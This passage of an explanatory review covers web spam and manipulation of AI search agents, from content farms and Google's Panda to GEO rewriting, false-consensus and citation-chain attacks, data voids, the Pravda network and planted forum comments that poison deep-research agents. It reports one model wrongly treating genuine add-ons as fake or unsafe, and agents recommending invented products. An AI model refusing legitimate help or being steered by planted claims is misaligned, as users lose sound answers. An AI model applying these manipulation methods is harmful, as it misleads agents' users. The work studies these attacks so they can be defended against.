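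Browsing agents, which operate a web browser for their users, are harder to single out. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), many use the same browser software as ordinary people, so a site cannot identify them from the IP address and user-agent string. The paper studies fingerprinting, which recognizes a visitor by finer traits of the browser and its behaviour. Website owners want fingerprinting to keep out unwanted bots, but a site that can reliably tell agents from people can also show false content only to the agents.

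Dagger could rely on the scam appearing in the copy of the page shown to people, because the scammer earned money only there. It loses that advantage when no person opens the page. A seller who wants an agent's recommendation can put a false claim only in the agent's copy and show people an ordinary page. If a user follows the citation, the claim then looks like the model's own mistake. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) moved detection to the visitor's side, which could help an agent's user only if the user's browser also opened the page.

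The copy shown to an agent may also differ very little from the copy shown to a person. Replacing a celebrity's biography with fake antivirus software changes almost every word on a page, but changing a rating from 3.9 to 4.8 can be enough to mislead an agent. Dagger would discard that page at its first step, which ignored differences of 10% or less. A detector for agents would have to visit the page under both the agent's identity and a person's, and compare the specific claims the answer depends on.

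### Demand Media and Panda

A content farm is a publisher that produces many cheap pages, chosen for the searches they will match. The pages are readable enough to show to anyone, so content farms had no need to hide anything. The best-known example was Demand Media, the Californian company behind the advice site eHow.

*The Answer Factory*, Daniel Roth's 2009 Wired profile of Demand Media, describes how the company chose its topics. Its software used data on what people searched for, what advertisers would pay to appear beside those searches, and how many pages already competed for them to estimate how much an article would earn over its lifetime. Freelancers turned the most promising terms into titles, and other freelancers wrote the articles for about $15 each. The company was publishing about 4,000 articles and videos a day.

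A hypothetical example shows why this method favours obscure topics. Suppose that 500 people a month search for how to insure a rented boat, a new article attracts 20% of them, and each visit earns 5 cents from advertising. The article earns $5 a month and repays its $15 fee in three months. A question about a film star might get 50,000 searches a month, but if the article attracts only 0.1% of them and earns half a cent per visit, it takes five years to repay the same fee. In this calculation, a better article earns more only if its quality improves its ranking.

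Content-farm pages gave the older detectors little to detect, because their sentences were normal and crawlers saw the same text as people. Google therefore tried to score quality more directly. Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts, two of its senior search engineers, told Wired in March 2011 that Google had shown sites to outside testers and asked questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card or give their children medicine it prescribed. Google then built a classifier to reproduce the testers' judgments from signals a computer could measure. It did not publish the signals, but it warned site owners that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the whole site's ranking.

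Google launched this update, Panda, in the United States on 24 February 2011 and said that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. As with Penguin, the figure does not measure how many of the changes were improvements. Google's one piece of evidence for improvement came from a browser extension it had recently released that let people block sites from their results. Panda demoted 84% of the few dozen most-blocked sites, even though it did not use the extension's data.

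Several farms lost most of their visibility at once. Sistrix, a German company that tracks how prominently sites appear in Google, estimated losses of 94% for Suite101, 93% for Associated Content and 87% for HubPages. eHow escaped the first release, but by Sistrix's estimate it lost about two-thirds of its visibility when Google extended Panda in April. Demand Media disputed the size of the loss but removed about 300,000 eHow articles that year. By then a much smaller company, it renamed itself Leaf Group in November 2016. HubPages moved each writer's pages to a separate subdomain and reported that some subdomains recovered, perhaps because Google's classifier then evaluated each one separately.

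### The 2024 rule on scaled content

Panda ended the boom for many content farms, but the business continued. In March 2024 Google replaced its rule against automatically generated text with a broader one against "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies whether people, software or both write the pages. Google therefore does not have to prove who wrote a page, but it still has to infer why the publisher made so many.

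Google expected the new rules and ranking changes, together with its work since 2022, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April it reported a 45% reduction. It did not publish the measurements behind either figure, so outsiders can only look for signs of improvement in results they collect themselves.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, tracked 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contained affiliate links, which earn the publisher a commission on sales, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Higher-ranked pages were on average more heavily optimized and showed signs of poorer writing. Google's updates reduced the spam for a while, but some of it returned.

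These findings don't refute Google's 45% figure. The researchers finished collecting search results in 2023, before the new rule existed, and Google did somewhat better at the end of the year-long study than at the start. Product reviews are also unusually lucrative for spammers, which makes them a poor guide to search as a whole, though a better one to what a shopping agent will find.

*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a later period, with repeated searches from October 2023. During the study, Google completed three core updates, which are broad changes to its ranking, and two updates against spam. Together they had no large effect on the average quality of the domains in the results, even though only 35.7% of the addresses returned for a search in October were still there the following March. The researchers warn that the averages may hide changes in particular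 groups of searches. A score for a whole domain also cannot reflect the removal of its worst pages. Neither study confirms Google's claimed reduction, and neither could have disproved it.

### Machine-written pages

Demand Media had to pay a person for every article, but a language model can write one for a few cents or less, so many more topics are profitable to cover. The model's prose also lacks most of the faults that Ntoulas and colleagues measured. They had wanted to check pages for grammar and meaning, but the software was too slow, so they measured the likelihood of word sequences instead. Text from a language model passes such a test easily because the model chooses likely words. Such text also uses articles and conjunctions at normal rates and need not be repetitive.

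Long before they could use language models, spammers had cruder ways to produce grammatical pages. *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2005) describes a large number of spam pages from a handful of servers in Germany, which software had assembled from grammatical German sentences. The researchers looked for phrases that recurred on other pages. This test is less effective against a language model, which can word every page differently. Tests that don't depend on the wording, such as counting host names per machine, still work.

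Another approach uses classifiers trained on human and machine writing. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used one called Pangram to examine the sources that AI assistants cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which cited 26,266 different pages. Of the 19,154 pages whose text they could extract, Pangram classed 3,056 (about 16%) as machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

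The 16% is probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 that the researchers had generated, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as machine-written. If it missed the same proportion of cited pages, the true share would be about 23%. This estimate assumes that a machine wrote all 105 articles, which the researchers could not verify. The researchers also checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no statement of AI use on any of them.

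Most of the machine-written pages came from obscure sites. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the machine-written sources. Reviewing the sites by hand is hard for a search company because 59% of the cited domains appeared only once. Blocking obscure domains would remove many of the machine-written pages, but it would also remove the work of honest specialists who publish there.

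However, a machine-written page isn't necessarily spam. Some of the flagged pages were on a US government archive of medical papers and on the site of the Times of India, and Pangram cannot distinguish a false article from an accurate one drafted with AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, and they asked no shopping questions, where sellers have the most to gain. *GEOHunter* (2026) points to another gap in such audits, which start from the answers rather than from the people who produce the cited pages. An auditor can count a hundred machine-written sources without discovering that one company published them all.

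## Which tricks work when a language model reads the search results

A content farm's page gets into an agent's answer only if a search system retrieves it and the model then relies on it, so the success rates of the two steps multiply. If the search system retrieves 2% of a spammer's pages and the model relies on 25% of those, 0.5% of the pages succeed. If the spammer can bypass retrieval, 25% succeed. Published success rates for attacks on AI search range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of the gap arises because some researchers made their pages compete for retrieval, while others gave them directly to the model.

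### What stops traditional spam

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested both filters with real spam for *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. They saved the top 50 Google results for each of 11,800 search terms, about a fifth related to illegal content and the rest from Google Trends. Classifiers picked out sites that used one of five techniques: link farms, keyword stuffing, cloaking, redirection from trusted sites with security holes, and "semantic confusion", which mixes an illicit advertisement into copied legitimate text. The researchers kept 200 examples of each technique. They ran the search terms that had led to these 1,000 sites on nine AI search systems, three times each, and counted an attack as successful if the final answer linked to the spam site.

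The systems were ChatGPT (using GPT-4o mini), Gemini 1.5, Perplexity's Sonar, Komo and five open-source programs that also used GPT-4o mini to write their answers. These models were already old when the paper appeared in March 2026.

On average, the systems stopped 15.7% of the attacks before searching. Retrieval stopped 98.2% of the rest, and the answer-writing step dropped 85.2% of what was left. At these rates, 843 of 1,000 attacks reach the search, about 15 get into the retrieved pages and about two end up as a link in the answer. The researchers combine these rates to get their headline figure of 99.78% blocked.

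Retrieval stopped so much spam partly because most of the systems rewrite the user's question before searching. When the researchers sent the rewritten searches to Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam site. A page tuned to one phrase can lose its ranking when the model changes a word. The systems also favoured well-known domains, and ChatGPT's share of links to such domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference gives spammers a reason to plant comments on trusted sites instead.

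ChatGPT let none of the sites through, but in 75.8% of cases it never searched. It refused about 31% of those requests on safety grounds and wrongly treated the rest as statements that needed no search. This would not protect a user who asks a proper question. The weakest defense was Komo's against semantic confusion, where 17% of the sites got past retrieval and about a quarter of those appeared in the answer. Keyword stuffing failed on every system.

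Tests by Chen, Hong and colleagues suggest that spam tuned to Google seldom works on AI search engines. The researchers conclude more broadly that AI search engines resist spam much better than traditional ones, but the design doesn't quite support that, because every site in the test had already succeeded on Google. Pages selected for ranking well in one engine will tend to do worse in any other, or in the same one with a different search phrase. The researchers also counted a site at position 45 as a success against Google, though few people would ever see it there.

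### Rewriting a page for the model

Other researchers have studied which kinds of text a model tends to use once it has retrieved them. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a paper of that name, released in 2023 and published in 2024. They rewrote one of five Google results in nine ways, had GPT-3.5 answer questions from the five, and measured how much of the answer drew on the rewritten page. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised the page's visibility by up to 40%, while keyword stuffing did little or nothing.

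In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages from both sides of disputed questions. The models' answers mostly agreed with the pages that were most relevant to the question. Features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. A model can quote a page at length and still give the opposite answer, so this result need not contradict the finding about references.

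Chen, Hong and colleagues later tried seven newer strategies on websites of their own. They built 450 sites, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product. Each strategy was used on 50 sites, while another 50 used semantic confusion and the last 50 were left plain. One strategy added the search queries a model was likely to produce when it rewrote the user's question. Another halved the average paragraph length, and others added images, links between the sites or question-and-answer headings. The researchers then asked each AI system for a recommendation ten times, restricting its search to these sites.

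Short paragraphs did best in most systems. In Perplexity, sites with short paragraphs made up 28% of the test sites retrieved and sites stuffed with likely searches made up 20%, compared with 7% for the plain ones. The paper describes this as doubling the manipulation rate. The figures are shares of all successes, so they show which of the nine groups did best, but not how often any group would succeed on the web. The effect also varied by system. In Perplexica, one of the open-source programs, sites stuffed with likely searches made up only 8%, compared with 20% for the plain ones. ChatGPT and Gemini refused to open any of the sites, so the experiment provides no evidence about either.

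The doubling is compatible with the 99.78%. Spam in the first test competed with the whole web, while the planted sites in the second competed only with each other, so the second test removed the filter that had stopped nearly all the older spam. Doubling a 0.22% chance of getting into an answer gives only 0.44%. A company whose page already ranks well, as Shopify's buyer's guide may, has much more to gain from shorter paragraphs. Adding likely searches could also help with open retrieval, because it counters the rewriting that had defeated the older spam, but the restricted test cannot show whether it does.

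The text of a listing can greatly affect where a model ranks it. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 rank sets of ten Amazon product listings. The models largely kept Amazon's order, and the last product never reached the top five. The researchers then had a language model write extra text for the last product and revise it after each ranking until the product rose. With the most effective style of text, the last product came first in 80.3% of trials. Some of this text imitated a customer's review that compared the product with its alternatives. The method assumes that the seller can see the competing listings and try repeatedly on the same model, which is harder when the listings keep changing.

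Generic rewriting has held up less well. *EcoGEO* (Ye, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared a plain product page with a version rewritten by a later GEO method, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B. The rewriting increased the share of answers that recommended the product in one of six comparisons, by less than a percentage point, made no difference in two and reduced the share in three. This doesn't strictly refute the result from Aggarwal and colleagues, who measured how much of an answer came from a page, but a seller who pays for GEO presumably wants the product recommended.

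### False evidence among real results

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) measured recommendations directly. The researchers wrote 44 requests for a product or service in health, finance, law and consumer technology, and saved real Google results for each. They replaced the first result, or the first three, with invented material promoting a particular brand. The agent could then search further or answer. The researchers assumed that the spammer had already got past retrieval, so their success rates apply only to the second filter.

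They tested each of 13 models with 264 attacks covering six kinds of manipulation. The table shows how often the final answer recommended the promoted brand.

| Manipulation | What the agent received | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | Text invisible to people that told the agent what to recommend | 0.3% | 2.3% (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Hidden claims | Supposed evidence in the same hidden places | 2.4% | 18.2% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
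| Misleading extract | A promotional search extract for a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% (MiniMax M2.7) |
| Forged authority | One page that looked institutional | 14.2% | 27.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| False consensus | Three pages of different kinds that agreed | 24.8% | 72.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Citation chain | An institutional page, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

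Misleading content worked far more often than commands. Text hidden in the same places on the same pages worked on Gemini 3 Flash in 2.3% of cases when it contained an instruction and in 18.2% when it contained a claim. Developers have trained models to recognize and refuse injected instructions, but a false review contains no instruction to refuse. The success of forged institutions and the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues observed both suggest that models now give more weight to apparent authority than Wan, Wallace and Klein found.

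The choice of model mattered even more. Across all six manipulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the promoted brand and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 0.8% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 21.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested 264 times, so its true rate could still be about 1%. GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the false pages and judged the answers, which might have favoured it. But the researchers found the same pattern when they repeated part of the test with pages rewritten by Claude, and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with all of GPT-5.4 mini's judgments in a sample.

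The two most resistant models seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results looked coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4 mini made only 1.4 searches per case on average, and the researchers think it relied on what it already knew. Its failure in a further test is consistent with this. The test asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. When three false pages promoted an invented add-on, GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in all ten scenarios and supplied the command to install it.

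Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the invented add-on every time, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when all the search results were genuine. In eight of them, it treated OpenClaw itself or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. Spammers can benefit from this too, because a flood of invented products may lead a cautious agent to reject the real ones.

In further tests on Gemini 3 Flash, one page from the false consensus succeeded in 39% of cases, two in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating a single institutional page two or three times made almost no difference, whereas Schuster and colleagues found that repetition had a large effect on older models. If the newer result holds for other models, removing copies will not help much.

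The order of the results had no measurable effect on Gemini 3 Flash either, although it had largely determined the rankings in the Amazon experiment. The difference between the tasks may explain this. A model ranking ten similar listings can keep the order it was given, but a model making a recommendation needs a reason for it, and a false review provides one at any position in the results.

Counting recommendations also misses smaller effects. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it had moved towards the spammer's claim. Among answers where the citation chain failed to win a recommendation, 15% still moved by at least 0.3. The models also could not reliably detect the problem by reviewing their own answers. After successful attacks in consumer technology, they rated their answers' credibility at 0.61 on average, while a separate judge that was not told about the attack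 gave 0.30.

A prompt that told the agent to scrutinize sources and cross-check claims reduced the attack success rate from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7, but only from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash. Running Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw made forged authority succeed 32 percentage points more often, while OpenClaw made two other models more resistant. Test results for a model may therefore not apply to a product built on it.

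The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in spring 2026. GPT-5.5 was used only in the add-on test, where it accepted 16 of 18 invented add-ons. Shao and colleagues tested later models, but not on whether they could recognize a false consensus on their own.

### Pages that support one another

An agent that finds an unfamiliar product can look for more information before recommending it. Ye and colleagues studied whether a seller can prepare for this by publishing a set of linked pages, which they call an evidence ecosystem. An entry page that resembles a buying guide introduces the product and links to an official site, a review, an expert article, a news report, a forum thread and a social media post. All of them describe the product consistently and refer to each other.

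The tests, published in May 2026, used only fictional products. The agent's first search returned nine real Google results plus one page about the product, in fifth place. The agent could open that page or ignore it, and could make up to five searches and read up to five pages. The table shows how often the agent recommended the product for two sets of shopping questions.

| Model | Questions | One plain page | One rewritten page | Six unlinked pages | Linked set |
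|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64 | 35.9% | 35.9% | 39.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 121 | 56.2% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 40.6% | 40.6% | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 121 | 52.9% | 53.7% | 58.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64 | 39.1% | 31.2% | 60.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 121 | 61.2% | 49.6% | 70.2% | 74.4% |

The linked set scored higher every time, though not always by much. With Claude, its lead over the unlinked pages on the smaller set was 7.8 points, or five questions out of 64. The researchers did not repeat the runs or test for statistical significance.

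The links themselves probably explain only part of the gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never followed one on the smaller set of questions, and GPT-5.1 did so in 9.4% of cases. A larger change came in the first round of searching, when GPT-5.1 opened the promoted result in 42.2% of cases if it looked like a buying guide and 14.1% if it was a plain product page. Links did help once the agent was on the entry page. When the researchers made GPT-5.1 open that page first, it recommended the product in 76.6% of cases without links and 89.1% with them. On the larger set, links raised the rate from 70.2% to 93.4%.

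Adding supporting pages also helped, as it does in a link farm. On the smaller set, GPT-5.1 recommended the product in 45.3% of cases with one supporting page behind the entry page, 50.0% with three, and 67.2% with six.

These rates are much higher than those in the endorsement study, even for a single plain page. With one such page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended an invented product in 41% to 53% of cases, whereas Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a promoted brand in 264 attacks. The newer model may be better at resisting manipulation, but the questions also differed. An open request for shopping ideas calls for a list of several products, and a plausible new product does not look out of place on it. A question about health or finance gives a model more reason to be careful. So neither rate is a general measure of how easily agents are misled.

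The seller also benefited from the products being fictional. Nobody else had written about them, so when the agent searched for one by name, all the results came from the seller's own pages. A real company can create the same situation by inventing a brand name or a technical term.

### Questions that few pages answer

Researchers call a topic with little credible information a data void. The term originally described a weakness of search engines, which have to return something even when nothing good exists. In an AI agent, a data void weakens both filters, the retrieval step and the model itself. Retrieval ranks pages against each other, so a lone page on a topic easily ranks first, and the model then has no other page to compare it with. The invented concept that Southern reported on also had no competing pages.

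In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that did not exist. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI* that Google and ChatGPT repeated the claim as fact within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Anthropic's Claude did not. The Gizmodo article also points out that one page could easily dominate the topic because hardly anyone had ever searched for it.

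Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain as champion. By then several blog posts and a BBC article had mentioned his claim. Germain thinks this coverage gave his page an advantage, even though the BBC article said the claim was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can strengthen it when a system detects that a page mentions the claim but not that the page denies it, and the second person to exploit a data void has a harder job than the first.

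When Gizmodo checked later, no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, according to Google's AI answer. ChatGPT, when pressed, attributed the story to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have corrected the answers, but news coverage had also added pages explaining the trick to a subject on which little had been published. Germain had published a second false ranking, of traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops, and Google's AI answer repeated it when the Scientific American interviewer looked it up.

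The hot-dog example was harmless, but Germain also found AI answers that repeated a cannabis gummy maker's claim that its products had no side effects. Other answers, about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts, came from press releases. Much of what people publish on these subjects is promotional, so a question can have thousands of matching pages and still lack independent evidence.

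### The dispute over the Pravda network

Data voids are also central to a dispute about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Few people visit these sites. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded in February 2025 that the network probably aimed to influence AI models. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The following month, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, according to The Decoder. Meduza (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers.

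Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full list of prompts, used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and counted claims that the chatbots had flagged as false. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim.

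The chatbots cited Pravda only in response to NewsGuard's questions and others that closely matched details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. They did not cite it for the three questions about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they had found nothing better. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot. Both called the claims false, but the writer describes the check as anecdotal.

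Both accounts can be true, because a data void explains how a page gets into an answer, while grooming describes what its publisher intended. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not others have covered it. But a network that copies all such material will also fill some voids without aiming at them. Lawfare likewise attributes some of the chatbots' failures to unintended effects of data voids and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

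Neither account explains most of the false answers in the experiment. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited a Pravda site. It may have taken the claims from other sources or its training data, or guessed wrong, and an audit of citations cannot show which.

There is still little evidence about manipulation through training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab expects this to skew future models' answers on topics that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test the effect because the training data for the model it examined, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material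 existed. The model did reproduce a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. It reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, so a page can be in Common Crawl without leaving a detectable trace in a model.

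## Planting recommendations on sites that are already trusted

The Pravda network publishes on its own obscure domains, which AI search systems rarely favour. A manipulator can avoid this problem by publishing on somebody else's site, such as Reddit or a newspaper's website.

A search engine has little evidence about a new page because nobody has linked to it yet, so it can use what it knows about the rest of the site. Google generally presumes that new pages match the quality of the other pages on their site. Its ranking systems work mainly on individual pages but also use some signals about the whole site, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The presumption is reasonable while the owner controls what appears on the site, but it fails when outsiders can leave a comment, rent a section or open an account.

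### Comment spam and nofollow

By 2003, spammers were using software to post comments on large numbers of blogs, and each comment linked to a site they wanted to promote. The comments cost almost nothing to post, and PageRank counted each link as a vote from the blog for that site.

Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005) announced the nofollow attribute, which blog software would automatically add to every link that a visitor posted. In Google's example, a spammer's comment invites readers to visit a "discount pharmaceuticals site". With nofollow, the comment looks the same and the link still works, but the link no longer raises the pharmacy's ranking. The blog does not lose any ranking for hosting the comment. WordPress, LiveJournal and other blog services signed up at once, and Microsoft's and Yahoo's search engines supported it.

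Willison (2005), in *rel="nofollow"*, welcomed nofollow as a way to make comment spam less profitable. He also relayed a prediction that spammers would continue anyway, hoping to hit an undefended site. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) noted that Google had turned off comments on its own blog. Nofollow was meant to protect search rankings, not comment sections, so this doesn't mean that it failed.

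*More Spam To Follow* (2005) objected that using nofollow on every comment would deny credit to useful links as well as spam. As a compromise, it suggested removing the attribute after a week or two, once the blog's owner had had time to delete any spam. But this only works on blogs that somebody maintains, where comment spam did the least harm.

In September 2019, Google began to treat nofollow as a hint instead of a strict rule, because ignoring nofollow links altogether had deprived it of useful information, such as evidence of unnatural linking patterns (Google, 2019). It also introduced separate labels for sponsored links and for links in user-generated content (UGC), the posts, comments and articles that anyone with an account can publish on a platform. Google said it would still generally not count links with any of these labels for ranking.

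Nofollow stops a comment from raising another page's ranking, but it has no effect on an AI agent that reads the comment itself. Suppose a manufacturer adds a comment to a popular forum thread about hot tubs, praising its own model for sciatica. The agent retrieves the thread because the thread already ranks well, and it reads the comment along with the rest. The comment doesn't need a link, because it can recommend the product by name.

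### Renting space on a reputable site

A company can also arrange for a reputable site to host its pages. The trade calls this "parasite SEO", according to Practical Ecommerce. Google's examples include a medical site with a page about the "best casinos" and an educational site with sponsored reviews of payday loans, supplied by a company that distributes the same page to other sites. These pages rank higher than they would on a new domain because the host has earned a good reputation with its own material.

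Google's policy against site reputation abuse took effect on 5 May 2024. Some of the sites Google reviewed were involved in the third-party pages they hosted, for example through licensing deals or part-ownership. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024) said that no amount of involvement by the host changed the nature of the content. The policy's current wording is less absolute. Google's reviewers now consider whether the host contributed to or supervised the pages enough for them to be part of its site. They look at the design, the quality, the stated authorship and whether the same text appears elsewhere, and no single factor is decisive.

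For example, Google would probably act against an unsigned article about cannabis oil on a business publication's site if an online marketplace supplied the text and the site's menus didn't link to it. Google would probably leave alone a clearly labelled coupon section that the publication helped to edit. Outside the European Economic Area, which has different arrangements, a violation can lead to a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer applies.

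A site owner who has received a manual action cannot solve the problem by moving the pages to another part of the same domain. Google objects to pages ranking well because of their host site's reputation, so moving the same text to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to cause trouble.

Google also has software that looks for sections that differ starkly from the rest of a site and ranks them as if they were separate sites, so they stop benefiting from the host's reputation. This is not a penalty, and Google does not have to establish why the pages are there.

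However, ranking a section separately only helps an agent at the retrieval step. If the agent still retrieves the page, its address contains the name of the newspaper or university, and the models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave more weight to sources that appeared authoritative. The host's reputation can therefore help the page both when a search engine ranks it and when a model reads it.

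Google's policy exempts forums and comment sections, where outsiders post nearly everything. Keeping planted recommendations out of them is largely up to the platforms and their moderators.

### Thirteen words in a forum thread

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested what a single planted comment could do to deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a long report with citations. They found that different searches on a topic often lead back to the same few community pages. A false comment on one of those pages can therefore turn up repeatedly among the dozens of pages an agent reads, even though an outsider cannot know the agent's exact searches in advance.

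Three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered 176 questions using Google results and the model GPT-4o mini. The questions came in 11 groups, each with differently worded questions on one topic, such as how to cancel an Xfinity internet contract or where to find Mexican food near Austin.

Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms for user-generated content (UGC), and more than half of these UGC pages were from Reddit. The researchers deliberately chose topics on which people seek advice from each other, so the UGC share would probably be lower for questions in general.

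A page's recurrence is the share of a group's questions for which an agent retrieves it. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, which gives that video a recurrence of 1. In at least 10 of the 11 groups, every agent retrieved some community page for two or more questions. Questions about cancelling Xfinity produced the most recurring pages (48 for STORM), while questions about weight-loss supplements produced at most one. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 of these pages in common, so a comment on one of them could reach users of both.

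The researchers placed software between each agent and its search service, so they did not have to post anything online. When a chosen page appeared in the genuine results, the software added a short recommendation for an invented product, restaurant or service. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged. In the main test, it added about 13 words to the search extract, which is normally about 25 words long. The agents usually see only this extract of a Reddit thread because Reddit blocks simple downloads.

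In one case, Co-STORM's report on Mexican food near Austin recommended an invented restaurant alongside real ones and cited Reddit as its source. The table gives the overall results.

| | STORM | Co-STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different pages retrieved per question | 28.4 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| Community pages retrieved for two or more questions in a group | 163 | 54 | 40 |
| **About 13 words on one page** | | | |
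| The agent received the planted words | 76.2% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| The report named the invented product | 37.1% | 30.7% | 21.7% |
| The report named it, if the agent had received the words | 48.6% | 50.6% | 37.8% |
| **About 13 words on each of three pages** | | | |
| The report named the invented product | 45.8% | 40.9% | 32.8% |
| **About 130 words at the end of three full threads** | | | |
| The report named the invented product | 30.7% | 18.8% | 18.3% |
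| The report named it, if the agent had received the words | 40.6% | 52.5% | 29.7% |

In the paper's detailed results, reports named the invented product in 22–37% of all runs, and in 38–51% of runs where the agent had received the planted text. The abstract gives the higher range as the share of reports that cited the planted text. For Co-STORM, the page came up in 60.6% of runs and about half of those reports named the product, or 30.7% of all runs. No report named an invented product that the agent had not been shown.

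Even the lower figures depend on favourable assumptions. For each target, the researchers chose the community page that the same agent had retrieved most often for the same questions. A real manipulator would have to guess the page from their own searches and would sometimes choose badly. In the main test, the researchers also assumed that the planted words would appear in the search extract, but the search engine selects which words to show and could easily omit a new comment in a long thread.

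The test with full threads avoids the second assumption. In that test, the planted text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved, yet Co-STORM named the product just as often once it had received the text. The researchers also put the text at the very end of each thread, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, whereas a real manipulator could use fake votes to move a comment towards the top.

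The agents' designs explain some of the differences between them. Co-STORM stored every search extract it received as evidence, while OmniThink kept only the passages closest in meaning to the section it was writing. Results also varied by topic. When STORM received the planted words, it always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that the model is more cautious about unknown cryptocurrencies. Some of these comparisons rest on only about ten reports.

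After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit community on medical supplements reported that they were already dealing with such comments. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from supplement forums through Co-STORM, with a planted recommendation for a nonexistent compound. The agent received the planted text for 99 questions and named the compound for 46, or 10% of all the questions. These questions were more varied than the earlier ones, so the same page came up less often.

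### Three defenses and their costs

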